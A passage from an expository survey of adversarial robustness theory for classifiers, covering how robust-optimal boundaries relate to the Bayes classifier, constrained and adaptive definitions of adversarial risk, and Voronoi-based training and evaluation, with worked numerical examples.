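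Frank reports a follow-up result that, for data with a density, adversarial training that minimizes a convex loss such as cross-entropy is guaranteed to reach the lowest robust error if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in this sense. When thresholds tie, one can therefore choose an accurate classifier, but ordinary adversarial training is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal one. The choice is easy in these examples, but nobody knows what the optimal classifiers for photographs are.

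### How far the boundary moves

At the Bayes boundary, the two classes are equally dense once each is weighted by how common it is. Frank derives the corresponding condition for robust error in one dimension. If the classifier answers +1 to the right of a boundary point a, and the densities are continuous there, then

$$p_1(a+\epsilon) = p_0(a-\epsilon),$$

where p₁ and p₀ are now the weighted densities. Moving a slightly to the right exposes class +1 inputs at a + ε and protects class −1 inputs at a − ε, and at the optimum the gain and the loss cancel. This gives a recipe for finding every optimal classifier up to equivalence. One solves the equation for all possible boundary points, forms every set of intervals that are longer than 2ε and have gaps longer than 2ε, and compares their robust errors.

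In most of Frank's examples, the optimal robust classifier's boundary lies within ε of the Bayes boundary. She proves that this always holds, up to equivalence, when the inputs are evenly spread over an interval and the class probabilities vary continuously, or, under mild conditions, when the classes don't overlap. If the two classifiers also have the same number of intervals, M, and neither density exceeds K, the optimal robust classifier's clean error is at most 4εMK above the Bayes error. With one interval, densities up to 1 and ε = 0.01, this increase is at most 4 percentage points.

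The boundary can move further. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed with mean 0, and class +1 has standard deviation 1 while class −1 has standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier answers +1 between −1.36 and 1.36. For a budget of 0.5, Frank's formula gives optimal boundaries at −2.35 and 2.35, a shift of almost twice the budget. Class +1 is dense just inside the old boundaries and class −1 is sparse outside them, so moving the boundaries outward protects more inputs than it exposes. The move lowers robust error from 51.9% to 45.5% but raises clean error from 33.9% to 38.9%. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique here, so no other classifier achieves the same robust error with lower clean error.

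*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) proves that, in any number of dimensions, the optimal robust classifiers converge to the Bayes classifier as the budget shrinks to zero. The convergence is in Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in either classifier's decision region to the nearest point in the other's. Earlier results showed only that the volume of the region where the classifiers disagree vanishes, which still allowed small areas of disagreement far from the Bayes boundary. The new theorem rules these out within any bounded part of the input space. It assumes that both classes have continuous, bounded densities. If the classes tie over a whole region, there are several Bayes classifiers, and the robust optimum ends up between the smallest and the largest of them.

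The argument is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal classifier assigns +1 to a point deep inside a region where class −1 is clearly more probable. Because the classifier is optimal, relabeling a ball around the point as −1 cannot lower the robust risk, which limits how much of the ball the +1 region can fill. Repeating the comparison with smaller balls tightens the limit by a factor of about ε each time. After as many rounds as there are dimensions, the limit is smaller than the volume of inputs that the adversary can move to that single point, which is impossible.

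To say how fast the convergence is, Morris and Murray need a non-degeneracy condition. The difference between the two weighted densities must be smooth, and its slope at the Bayes boundary must stay above some positive constant. Otherwise the classes could be almost equally probable over a wide area, where even a weak adversary could move the boundary a long way. With this condition, the distance is at most a constant times

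$$\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$$

for inputs with d coordinates. To halve this bound in one dimension, the budget must shrink by a factor of 8. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image the factor is 2 to the power 3,074, so the bound says nothing useful about images. Morris and Murray blame the crude volume estimates in their proof and expect the true distance to be proportional to ε. Frank's example with the two spreads fits their guess, since for small budgets its boundaries move by about 1.7 times the budget.

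### What remains when the distribution is known

All these results describe the optimum for a known distribution. A real classifier has to learn from examples, and *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) works out how much error comes from limited data and how much from the adversary.

Their main tool is the boundary susceptibility probability, B_ε(f), which is the probability that the classifier f gives more than one answer within an input's ball. Unlike the boundary error, it also counts inputs that f classifies wrongly, so it depends only on where the inputs lie and where f changes its answer, and the labels play no part. With R* for the Bayes error, every classifier satisfies

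$$\tfrac12\big[R(f)-R^*+B_\epsilon(f)\big] \;\le\; R_\epsilon(f)-R^* \;\le\; R(f)-R^*+B_\epsilon(f).$$

The proof treats each input separately. If f gives the same answer throughout the ball, the adversary adds no errors. If f gives both answers, the adversary can always cause an error. The Bayes classifier would be wrong at most half the time, so the excess is between one half and one. For the Bayes classifier in the clinic, the clean excess is zero and B_ε is 10%, so the robust excess must lie between 5% and 10%. Its actual value is 8%.

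Zhang, Peng and Yang then ask how small the robust excess R_ε(f) − R* can be after training on n examples, in the worst case over a family of distributions. The inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with an l2 budget, and two numbers describe the family. The smoothness β limits how abruptly the class probability η changes. With β = 1, it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance. The exponent α says how rare near-ties are, because the share of inputs with η within t of one half is at most a constant times t to the power α. If β is the same in every direction and αβ is below 1, the best possible excess is, up to constant factors,

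$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)} + \epsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}.$$

The first term is the familiar error from learning with limited data. The second doesn't contain n and is the worst-case excess of the best classifier for a known distribution, so neither more data nor a better algorithm can reduce it. In one dimension with β = 1 and α = 1/2, the sum is n^(−1/2) + ε^(3/4). A million examples bring the first term down to 0.001, but with ε = 0.01 the second stays at 0.032. When αβ is above 1, the second term is proportional to ε, and when αβ equals 1, it can gain a logarithmic factor.

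If smoothness differs between directions, the first term depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness over all directions, and the second depends only on the least smooth direction. Making the other directions smoother can speed up learning, but it doesn't change how the adversary's share grows with the budget.

The second term comes from narrow regions where η crosses one half and then returns. A classifier can follow these crossings, which adds about ε to the share of susceptible inputs for each region, or ignore them, which lowers clean accuracy by about h^(β + 1) for a region of width h. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the two losses are equal at a width of about 0.1, ignoring constants. The best robust classifier may therefore ignore regions several times wider than 2ε, even though such regions still contain inputs that the adversary can't push out.

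Smoothing conflicts with clean accuracy, though only mildly in this theory. In the one-dimensional case, if the budget shrinks with the number of examples as n^(−1/2), the best robust excess falls as n^(−3/8). If the learning method must also achieve the best possible rate for clean error, its robust excess falls only as n^(−1/3). For a million examples, this excess is about 1.8 times as large, again ignoring constants.

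Zhang, Peng and Yang also built a classifier that fits simple curves to small patches of the input space and chooses the patch size by robust error on held-out data. They tested it on 569 breast tumours, using three measurements of each and perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.08 after rescaling. Its average test error was 6.35%, compared with 6.79% for a neural network adversarially trained with PGD and 7.01% for TRADES. The theory suits problems with few dimensions, like this one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so with the same α and β as above the first term is n^(−1/2049), and 50,000 training images reduce it by only about half a percent.

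## The case for excluding perturbations that cross the Bayes boundary

An adversary that can move an input anywhere within a fixed ball can push it across the Bayes boundary, and robustness then requires the classifier to keep its original answer on the other side. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) argue that when a perturbation changes the true class, a classifier is right to change its answer, so the change should not count as an error. Under their definition, which excludes such perturbations, no classifier is more accurate or more robust than the Bayes classifier.

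The case begins with people, who recognise photographs accurately and are rarely misled by small perturbations. If accuracy and robustness were incompatible in general, people could not have both. This is a fair argument against a general conflict, but it gives the new definition little support. People give the same answer throughout a fixed ball of perturbations too small to notice, so the definition has nothing to exclude there.

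### From an oracle to the Bayes classifier

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, had already proposed a similar change. Most earlier definitions set two conditions for an adversarial example x′. It had to be close to the original input x, and the classifier f had to answer differently there. Wang and colleagues added an oracle o, meaning whatever process produces the true labels for the task, such as a group of human annotators. The oracle must give both inputs the same label:

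$$f(x')\neq f(x),\qquad d(x,x')<\epsilon,\qquad o(x')=o(x).$$

They compute the distance d from the features that the oracle uses, because a person reading a handwritten zero ignores the background pixels. The oracle can also be a machine, such as a virtual machine that runs PDF files to check whether they are harmful. An altered file is then an adversarial example if it is still harmful but the classifier now labels it harmless.

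Wang and colleagues also pointed out that the older definitions assume the oracle's label almost never changes within the distance ε. If so, the third condition follows from the second and can be dropped. They considered only oracles without noise and left noisy labels for later work, so their analysis doesn't cover problems like the clinic, where the measurement doesn't always determine the diagnosis. The Bayes classifier can still serve as the reference there, because it assigns one label to each measurement.

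### Two definitions of constrained risk

Suggala and colleagues start with any reference classifier g, for example human vision. The adversary may move an input X only to points in the set

$$S(X)=\{X' : \|X'-X\|\le\epsilon \text{ and } g(X')=g(X)\}.$$

Their adversarial risk is the probability that f agrees with the reference at the original input but not at some permitted point:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\Pr\big[f(X)=g(X) \text{ and some } X'\in S(X) \text{ has } f(X')\neq g(X)\big].$$

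If f already disagrees with g at X, they count this as an ordinary error, not an adversarial one. A low adversarial risk therefore means little by itself. Both a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and one that contradicts g at every input have zero adversarial risk. So they minimise the sum R(f) + λR_adv(f), where R is the clean risk and the weight λ sets the importance of robustness.

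Kim and Wang use the Bayes classifier f_B as the reference and define a single risk. They compare the classifier's answer with the sampled label Y, the label that the data point actually has. Their "sensible" adversary replaces X with

$$\tilde X=\begin{cases}X & \text{if } f_B(X)\neq Y,\\ \text{the worst point for } f \text{ in } S(X) & \text{if } f_B(X)=Y,\end{cases}$$

and the constrained risk is the probability that f answers wrongly at this point. The adversary thus leaves alone every point that the Bayes classifier gets wrong. Rearranging the terms, as Kim and Wang do in their proof, gives

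$$R_{\text{con}}(f)=R(f)+\Pr\big[f(X)=f_B(X)=Y \text{ and some } X'\in S(X) \text{ has } f(X')\neq Y\big].$$

When g = f_B and λ = 1, this differs from the sum used by Suggala and colleagues only in that Kim and Wang require the Bayes classifier's prediction to match the sampled label.

In the clinic, suppose the budget is 0.05 and a classifier with a clean risk of 7% predicts disease from 0.45 upwards. Between 0.45 and 0.5, it predicts disease while the Bayes classifier predicts no disease. The adversary can push every patient between 0.40 and 0.45 into that range without changing the Bayes classifier's prediction. These patients are 5% of the total, and Suggala and colleagues add all of them to the clean risk to get 12%. But a fifth of them are sick, and the classifier misdiagnoses those patients even without an adversary, so the sum counts them twice. Kim and Wang add only the healthy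 ones, who are 4% of all patients, and get a constrained risk of 11%.

### Why the conflict disappears

The main result takes only a few lines to prove. The adversary may always leave the input unchanged, so the constrained risk of any classifier is at least its clean risk. Its clean risk is at least that of the Bayes classifier. And for the Bayes classifier, constrained and clean risk are equal, because by definition its answer is the same at every permitted point. Together,

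$$R_{\text{con}}(f)\;\ge\;R(f)\;\ge\;R(f_B)\;=\;R_{\text{con}}(f_B).$$

The Bayes classifier therefore minimises both risks. If the reference is the Bayes classifier, it also minimises the sum R(f) + λR_adv(f) for any weight λ, because R_adv(f_B) is zero.

The proof holds for any data distribution and any budget, so excluding perturbations that cross the Bayes boundary removes every conflict described so far. With stripes as wide as the budget, the Bayes classifier's robust error falls from 100% over the fixed ball to zero. For the two normal distributions with an 80/20 split, it falls from 20.8% to 11.2%, which is the clean error. In the model with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, it falls from about 99% to less than 0.1%.

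The Bayes classifier has zero adversarial risk here by definition, because any classifier does when it serves as its own reference. The theorem also relies on the Bayes classifier having the lowest clean risk, so a different reference can bring back the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Suppose the clinic's reference predicts the disease from 0.47 upwards. It has a clean risk of 5.8% and an adversarial risk of zero. The Bayes classifier has a clean risk of 4% but now an adversarial risk of 5%, because the adversary can push patients between 0.50 and 0.55 below 0.50 without changing the reference's prediction. If the weight on adversarial risk is above 0.36, the reference has a lower total risk than the Bayes classifier, despite being less accurate.

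Suggala and colleagues justify using the Bayes classifier by pointing out that people often supply the labels and also judge whether a perturbation has changed the class. For such tasks, they treat the human annotator as the Bayes classifier. The theorem doesn't prove this assumption about the labels.

They also prove a version for the logistic loss, a smooth loss suitable for training. It requires the class probability η to differ from one half by more than some constant γ almost everywhere. The proof uses the score

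$$\xi=\ln\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma},$$

which corresponds to a predicted probability of ½ + γ. Suppose a classifier's score in favour of the Bayes answer is below ξ on some set of inputs. Moving these scores part of the way up to ξ lowers the average clean loss, because the Bayes answer is at least as probable as ξ implies. The adversarial term doesn't grow, since the lowest scores rise the most. A classifier with such a set can't be optimal, so every optimal classifier gives the Bayes answer almost everywhere. In the clinic, γ can be anything below 0.3, which allows ξ to be almost 1.39.

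### Is the Bayes classifier the only minimiser?

Kim and Wang claim that only the Bayes classifier minimises constrained risk. Their proof relies on clean risk having a single minimiser, which is true only if the data determine the Bayes classifier everywhere. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives conditions that ensure this. The combined density of the classes must be positive at every input, and a condition much like Morris and Murray's must rule out near-ties over a wide area around the Bayes boundary.

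If the classes tie throughout a region, there are several Bayes classifiers. Each permits different perturbations, and each has the lowest constrained risk when it is the reference. Suggala and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that ties have probability zero.

Even without ties, clean risk determines the Bayes classifier only up to a set of probability zero. Changing the classifier on such a set can raise its constrained risk, just as Frank found for the fixed ball. In the clinic example, answering "disease" at the single value 0.3 added 10 points to the fixed-ball risk, and it also raises the constrained risk from 4% to 14%. Suggala and colleagues conclude from their theorem that ordinary training is enough when the Bayes classifier is unique up to probability zero and training finds the exact optimum. The modified classifier complicates this conclusion because it is also an exact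 optimum of clean risk, yet it is not robust. Suggala and colleagues also prove that slightly suboptimal classifiers can be extremely vulnerable even to the constrained adversary.

Gaps in the support cause a bigger problem. Kim and Wang address them by distinguishing a true distribution, which covers the whole input space, from an observed one, which covers only part of it. A classifier minimises the constrained risk on the observed data if it agrees with the Bayes classifier at every permitted perturbation of those data. The minimiser is unique if every possible input lies within the perturbation budget of an observed input.

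Their example has inputs spread evenly over a unit square, and the class changes at the vertical line halfway across. Observed data come only from nine small squares that cover a quarter of the area. A classifier can be right on all nine and wrong everywhere else, which gives it zero error on the observed data and 75% error on the true distribution. Under a constrained adversary with an l-infinity budget of 0.02, an optimal classifier must also be right in a margin of 0.02 around each small square, which lowers the worst-case error on the true distribution to about 62%. At a budget of 1/12, the enlarged squares fill the whole area, and only the Bayes classifier is optimal.

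Here constrained robustness improves clean accuracy because it requires correct answers where the sample has no data. Ordinary adversarial training also seems to improve clean accuracy in this example, judging by Kim and Wang's description, although they say it does not. Within the enlarged squares, the fixed-ball optimum is wrong only on a strip 0.02 wide. If 60% of the data belong to the class on the right, the optimum's worst-case error is about 63%, far below 75%.

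This benefit depends on knowing the Bayes classifier's labels outside the observed support, because they determine which perturbations ending there to forbid. The observed data don't provide these labels. In the example, Kim and Wang know them because they chose the true distribution. For photographs, the constraint needs a rule that extends the Bayes classifier beyond the data, such as the ground-truth classifier of Petersen and Zech.

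### When a fixed ball costs nothing

Suggala and colleagues also asked when the older definition causes no conflict. Their answer is a margin condition, which requires that the ball around almost every data point stays on one side of the Bayes boundary:

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } X' \text{ with } \|X'-X\|\le\epsilon \text{ has } f_B(X')\neq f_B(X)\big]=0.$$

This probability is the Bayes classifier's boundary susceptibility, so by the inequality of Zhang, Peng and Yang, the classifier's fixed-ball risk equals the Bayes error exactly when the margin condition holds. Their minimax results assume that the data have positive density everywhere on a cube. Under this assumption, the margin condition fails at every positive budget unless the Bayes classifier assigns the same label almost everywhere. The margin condition therefore requires a gap in the data around the Bayes boundary.

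Suggala and colleagues remove their constraint on the adversary in two steps. In their Theorem 2, the adversary may use the whole ball, but they still compare the classifier's answers with those of the reference. In Theorem 3, they compare its answers with the sampled label, which turns the adversarial term into the boundary error R_ε(f) − R(f). The objective becomes

$$R(f)+\lambda\big[R_\epsilon(f)-R(f)\big],$$

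and with λ = 1 it is the ordinary fixed-ball risk. If some Bayes classifier satisfies the margin condition, every minimiser of either objective is a Bayes classifier. The reason is that the adversary can't change the answer of this Bayes classifier at almost any data point, so its adversarial term is zero. Any classifier that differs from it on a set of positive probability has a higher clean risk and can't make up for this with a negative adversarial term.

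The margin condition doesn't require noise-free labels. Suggala and colleagues tested the theorem on inputs spread evenly over two squares with side length 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). In the right square, 70% of points belong to class +1 and 30% to class −1, and in the left square the proportions are reversed, so the Bayes error is 30%. One Bayes classifier separates the squares along the vertical line through zero, which is at distance 1 from each square, so its margin is 1.

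Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points with the fixed-ball objective had a clean error of 30%, the lowest possible, at l-infinity budgets up to 1. At larger budgets, the clean error could rise, but only when the weight on robustness was large.

When the objective counts errors, the weight on boundary error determines whether the Bayes classifier or a constant classifier has the lower total. At a budget of 1.2, the adversary can push a tenth of the data across the central line. The Bayes classifier labels 70% of these points correctly, so its boundary error is 7%. Its clean error is 30%, so its total is 30% plus 7% times the weight. A constant classifier has no boundary error but a clean error of 50%, so its total is lower only if the weight is above about 2.9.

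Theorem 4 applies this comparison to data on which no Bayes classifier satisfies the margin condition. Let q be the smallest share of data, over all Bayes classifiers, that lies within the budget of the classifier's boundary. A Bayes classifier is right at least half the time on the data this close to its boundary, and the adversary can change all of those answers, so its boundary error is at least q/2. A constant classifier has no boundary error, so its total is at most 1. When λ is greater than 2/q, every Bayes classifier has a total above 1, which is worse than the constant classifier's, so none of them is a minimiser.

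The weight in this proof is always above 2, because q is at most 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training, which uses a weight of 1, gives up clean accuracy whenever the margin condition fails. The clinic is a counterexample, since a tenth of its patients lie within 0.05 of the boundary and the Bayes classifier still has the lowest possible fixed-ball risk. The classifier stops being optimal just above a weight of 1, where the threshold at 0.45 gives a lower total. The margin condition is therefore enough to prevent a conflict at every weight, but it isn't necessary at a weight of 1.

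Suggala and colleagues also used Theorem 3 to explain why larger networks tend to be more robust even after ordinary training, as Mądry and colleagues had observed. A larger network can come closer to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest clean and robust risk under the margin condition. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with small budgets, larger networks had a lower combined error after ordinary training and a lower clean error after adversarial training. Both trends fit the theorem, but they are weak evidence that the margin condition holds for these images, since larger networks might improve on both measures without it.

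### The error that remains near the boundary

Kim and Wang give an example in which the margin condition fails and the fixed-ball optimum differs from the Bayes classifier. Inputs again lie in the unit square. Class 0 is uniform on the left half and class 1 on the right half, so the classes don't overlap and only the horizontal coordinate matters. Suppose class 1 makes up 60% of the data and the budget is 0.1. The density along the horizontal axis is then 0.8 on the left and 1.2 on the right.

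The Bayes classifier has its threshold at 0.5 and makes no clean errors. A fixed-ball adversary can change its answer between 0.4 and 0.6, which gives an error of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 20%. Moving the threshold to the left protects points of the more common class but leaves more points of the rarer class misclassified under attack. The fixed-ball error is lowest at a threshold of 0.4, where the adversary can no longer change the answer for any point of class 1. The classifier then fails only on the points of class 0 between 0.3 and 0.5, which make up 16% of the data. Half of these lie between 0.4 and 0.5, where the classifier is wrong even without an adversary, so its clean error is 8%.

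A constrained adversary can't make the Bayes classifier fail at all. Against the fixed-ball optimum, it can still move points of class 0 from anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4 to just above 0.4, since these moves stay in the left half. The constrained error of that classifier is therefore also 16%. Two more thresholds show what happens close to the Bayes boundary:

| Threshold | Clean error | Fixed-ball error | Constrained error |
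|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (fixed-ball optimum) | 8.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.49 | 0.8% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| 0.50 (Bayes classifier) | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 1.2% | 20.4% | 13.2% |

Moving the threshold by 0.01 barely affects the fixed-ball error, but it raises the constrained error from zero to 8.8% or 13.2%. The constrained adversary can't move points across the Bayes boundary, but it can move them right up to it. It can therefore push points from up to 0.1 away into any gap between a trained classifier's boundary and the Bayes boundary, however narrow. The constrained error is zero only if the two boundaries match exactly, and training on a finite sample can't guarantee that.

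Kim and Wang also prove that no classifier has a lower fixed-ball error than the Bayes classifier on data farther than the budget from the Bayes boundary. The ball around such a point doesn't reach the boundary, so the adversary can't add to the Bayes classifier's clean error, which is already the lowest possible. In the example, the Bayes classifier is robust for inputs below 0.4 or above 0.6, whereas the fixed-ball optimum fails between 0.3 and 0.4, on 8% of the data. But the fixed-ball optimum is robust on the points of class 1 between 0.5 and 0.6, which are 12% of the data, and this accounts for its advantage of 4 percentage points.

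The distance between the boundaries of the two optimal classifiers here is exactly the budget, ε. Morris and colleagues prove that for two classes with continuous densities, under the conditions described above, the distance is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. If the boundary has corners, their bound is proportional to √ε. The result for smooth boundaries confirms Morris and Murray's conjecture and replaces their much weaker bound. But its constant can grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, so the distance could still be many times the budget for a CIFAR-10 image.

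Excluding perturbations that cross the Bayes boundary removes the conflict from the measure, but the Bayes classifier's fixed-ball error in the example is still 20%. Kim and Wang accept this error as "reasonable gullibility". This is sensible if an input moved from 0.55 to 0.45 now belongs to class 0. If the true class hasn't changed, as with the clinic's faulty instrument, the classifier makes a real mistake that the constrained error of zero doesn't count.

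## Other ways to limit perturbations by the true classes

Suggala and colleagues, like Kim and Wang, cut off the fixed ball at the Bayes boundary. Their definitions use the same perturbation budget for every data point and don't specify where the boundary lies in regions without data. Other researchers give each point its own permitted region, or replace the unknown boundary with distances between samples. One proposal keeps the whole ball and changes the correct label inside it.

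### A separate ball for each point

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a single perturbation budget can't suit data whose classes lie close together in one place and far apart in another. Their example has four points in the plane. On the left, a point of class 0 is at height 0.9 and a point of class 1 is at height 1.1. On the right, the heights are 0.9 and 2. Because of the pair on the left, no classifier can be accurate and robust at all four points with a budget above 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is accurate and robust with a budget of 0.1, so it is optimal for a fixed budget. But on the right it is only 0.1 above the lower point, while a boundary midway between the two points would be 0.55 from each.

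They therefore drop the budget. Around each data point, they take the largest ball on which the Bayes classifier is constant, and require the trained classifier to be constant there too. Their adaptive robust loss counts an error if the trained classifier mislabels the point or changes its prediction inside this ball.

The ball may extend beyond the support, so the Bayes classifier must be defined there too. Chowdhury and Urner use the "margin-canonical" Bayes classifier, which assigns an input outside the support the class of the nearest region with data. For the two squares in the experiment of Suggala and colleagues, this puts the boundary on the vertical line halfway between them. It also finds the true boundary in Kim and Wang's example with nine small squares, but only because the squares lie symmetrically around it. The rule is a convention about distance that the data can't confirm.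 If the true class changed at 0.40, in the gap between two columns of squares, the rule would still put the boundary in the middle of the gap, at 0.33.

The margin-canonical classifier has the lowest possible adaptive loss, for the same reason that the Bayes classifier minimises constrained risk.

Chowdhury and Urner also show when a single budget does little harm. The margin rate Φ(r) is the share of data within distance r of the margin-canonical classifier's boundary (its boundary susceptibility). At a budget of r, the Bayes classifier's robust risk exceeds the lowest possible robust risk by at most Φ(r), and the clean risk of any optimal robust classifier exceeds the Bayes error by at most Φ(r). Both bounds follow from the inequality of Zhang, Peng and Yang. In the clinic, Φ(0.05) is 10%, but the clean errors of the optimal thresholds differ by at most 3 percentage points.

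Chowdhury and Urner prove that, for some data with a gap between the classes, exceeding the safe budget by any amount makes the two optimal classifiers disagree on half of all inputs. The bound of Morris and colleagues on the distance between the optimal boundaries doesn't apply to such data, because it assumes the data have no gaps.

### Estimating the balls from samples

Computing the adaptive loss requires knowing the Bayes classifier. As a substitute, Chowdhury and Urner measure the distance ρ from each training sample to the nearest sample with a different label, and draw a ball of radius cρ around the sample. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels can't overlap, so a classifier can be right on all of them. Checking a classifier on a whole ball is difficult, so they check it on m random points from each ball, which they give the sample's label. These points can also serve as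 training data.

With c = 1/2, the substitute is conservative. Suppose the clinic's labels had no noise and the disease were present exactly at values of 0.5 and above. A patient at 0.3 is 0.2 from the boundary, so the definition gives a ball of radius 0.2. With many samples, the nearest patient with the other diagnosis is also about 0.2 away, but the substitute halves this distance, giving a radius of about 0.1.

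Noisy labels cause a larger error. In the actual clinic, a fifth of patients between 0.4 and 0.5 are sick, so the nearest sick patient to the one at 0.3 is at about 0.4, which gives a radius of 0.05. Inside the mixed zone, the balls shrink to almost nothing as the sample grows, because patients with the other diagnosis are so close. More data therefore don't bring the substitute closer to the definition.

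The guarantee for this method therefore assumes noise-free labels. Under that assumption, Chowdhury and Urner prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, still approaches zero clean error when it uses the added random points. They conjecture that the same holds for other learning methods that approach the best possible clean error. The number of samples in their proof grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for images. The later version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), also argues for radii that depend on the data.

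### Regions that extend away from the other class

A ball has the same radius in every direction, so its size depends on the closest part of the boundary, even on the side facing away from it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, avoid this restriction. They arrived independently at essentially the same extension of the Bayes classifier, which they call the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, but they chose a different region around each point. For a point x where class +1 is more probable, the region is

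$$V_x=\{x' : \|x'-x\| < \text{distance from } x' \text{ to the data region where } \eta\le\tfrac12\}.$$

The region contains every input that is closer to x than to any possible data point of the other class. For the clinic's patient at 0.3, it includes everything below 0.4, with no lower limit. The upper limit is 0.4 because that is halfway between the patient and the sick region, which starts at 0.5. An input at 0.42 is outside because it is closer to the sick region than to 0.3.

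The neighbourhood-preserving classifier is constant on each of these regions, so requiring robustness there doesn't reduce accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri state that no classifier can match the Bayes classifier's accuracy while being robust on strictly larger regions at every point. The combined territory of the two classes can't grow, because their regions already fill all the space apart from the boundary, but the regions around individual points can. In the clinic example, each patient's region could be the patient's whole side of the boundary. These regions are larger than V everywhere, and the Bayes classifier is still constant on them.

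A learning method can only approach this ideal, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri shrink the regions slightly. An input belongs to the shrunken region if its distance to x is less than κ times its distance to the other class, with κ below 1. A method is "neighbourhood consistent" if, for every such κ, the share of data it classifies correctly throughout the shrunken region approaches the accuracy of the Bayes classifier as the training set grows.

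They show that some classical methods have this property without any adversarial training. One is the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which takes a majority vote among the k closest training samples. For good clean accuracy, k must grow with the number of samples n, while k/n approaches zero. For neighbourhood consistency, k must also grow faster than log n.

In the clinic example, a group of 11 neighbours in the mixed zone has the wrong majority about 1.2% of the time, which hardly affects clean accuracy. But with 10,000 patients there are about 2,000 different groups of neighbours in that zone, and some 20 of them will have the wrong majority. An adversary needs only one point in a patient's region where the neighbours have the wrong majority. The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with k, while the number of groups grows in proportion to n, so k has to grow faster than log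 n to eliminate every wrong majority.

Kernel classifiers label an input by a weighted vote over all the samples, with weights that fall with distance. They are neighbourhood consistent if the weights fall fast enough, as with a Gaussian, and the width of the weighting function shrinks slowly enough as the data grow. Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and label each by a vote over the samples in it, can fail to be neighbourhood consistent even when their clean accuracy is optimal. A cell outside the support contains no samples, so its label is arbitrary, even though some of its inputs may lie in a data point's region.

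Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernels on synthetic circles with 20% of labels flipped, so no classifier can exceed 80% accuracy. With an exponential kernel, accuracy over the shrunken regions approached 80% for κ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, most slowly for the largest regions. With a polynomial kernel, whose weights fall too slowly with distance, clean accuracy also appeared to converge, but accuracy over the regions did not. They ran only three trials of 20 test points each, which is enough to show the trend but not to measure it precisely.

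### Voronoi cells as a training constraint

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) replaces the fixed ball used in adversarial training with each sample's Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to that sample than to any other. This removes the need to choose a budget.

Their main argument is that covering the relevant inputs with balls around the training samples can take more samples than a nearest-neighbour classifier needs. Real data often occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of the input space, and a robust classifier must be correct in a tube around it. The balls may cover only a tiny fraction of this tube. Suppose the two classes lie on parallel plates that are 2 apart. The ideal boundary is halfway between them, so the largest sensible radius for the balls is 1. To cover every input at height 0.5 above a plate, the balls need a sample within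 0.87 of every point on that plate. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs a sample only within 1.41 to classify these inputs correctly, because they are at least 1.5 from the other plate.

The gap grows exponentially with the dimension of the plates. Training with balls needs roughly 2.7 times as many samples for two-dimensional plates and about 18,000 times as many for 20-dimensional plates. The comparison assumes that training with balls guarantees nothing outside them. A real network may still classify points there correctly, so the proof overstates the disadvantage of ordinary adversarial training in practice.

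The algorithm in the paper allows a larger set of perturbations than the Voronoi cell does. For each training image, it finds the ten nearest samples in each of the other classes, which makes 90 samples for a ten-class dataset. It then moves the image in small steps that raise the loss, and stops when a step would bring the image closer to one of these samples than to the original image. Samples of the same class impose no limit, because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell see no benefit in stopping the adversary from moving around within a class. The perturbed image can even enter the cell of another class's sample, if that sample isn't among the ten nearest in its class.

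They measured robustness by the average accuracy over a range of budgets. For plates in a space with 500 extra dimensions, the Voronoi constraint raised this average from 0.87 to 0.92. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Voronoi network was 76.3% accurate at an l-infinity budget of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained for a budget of only 0.3. Retraining that network at 0.4 raised its average from 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the Voronoi network. On CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 0.29, but the Voronoi network had lower clean accuracy. These figures come from FGSM and a simple iterative attack, so a stronger attack might lower them.

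### Voronoi cells as a measure of robustness

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, measure robustness with an adversary that must stay inside both the sample's Voronoi cell and the fixed ball around it. Here every other sample bounds the cell, including samples of the same class, so no two permitted regions overlap. If the ball's radius is less than half the distance between the closest pair of samples, the balls lie inside the cells and the measure equals ordinary robust accuracy.

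Letting samples of the same class also bound the cells doesn't change which classifiers get a perfect score. If an input is closer to a cat image than to any dog image, its nearest sample must be a cat, so the cat images' cells together cover the same inputs under either rule. Imperfect classifiers can score differently, because a wrong answer at one input counts against one image if all samples bound the cells, but against every cat image closer to that input than the nearest dog image if only the other class does.

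The permitted region is easier to compute than the full cell because samples more than twice the perturbation budget away can't affect it. If too many samples remain, Kim and colleagues use only the nearest ones to bound the accuracy. Omitting the others enlarges the region, which gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, they also shrink the ball to just under half the distance to the nearest omitted sample.

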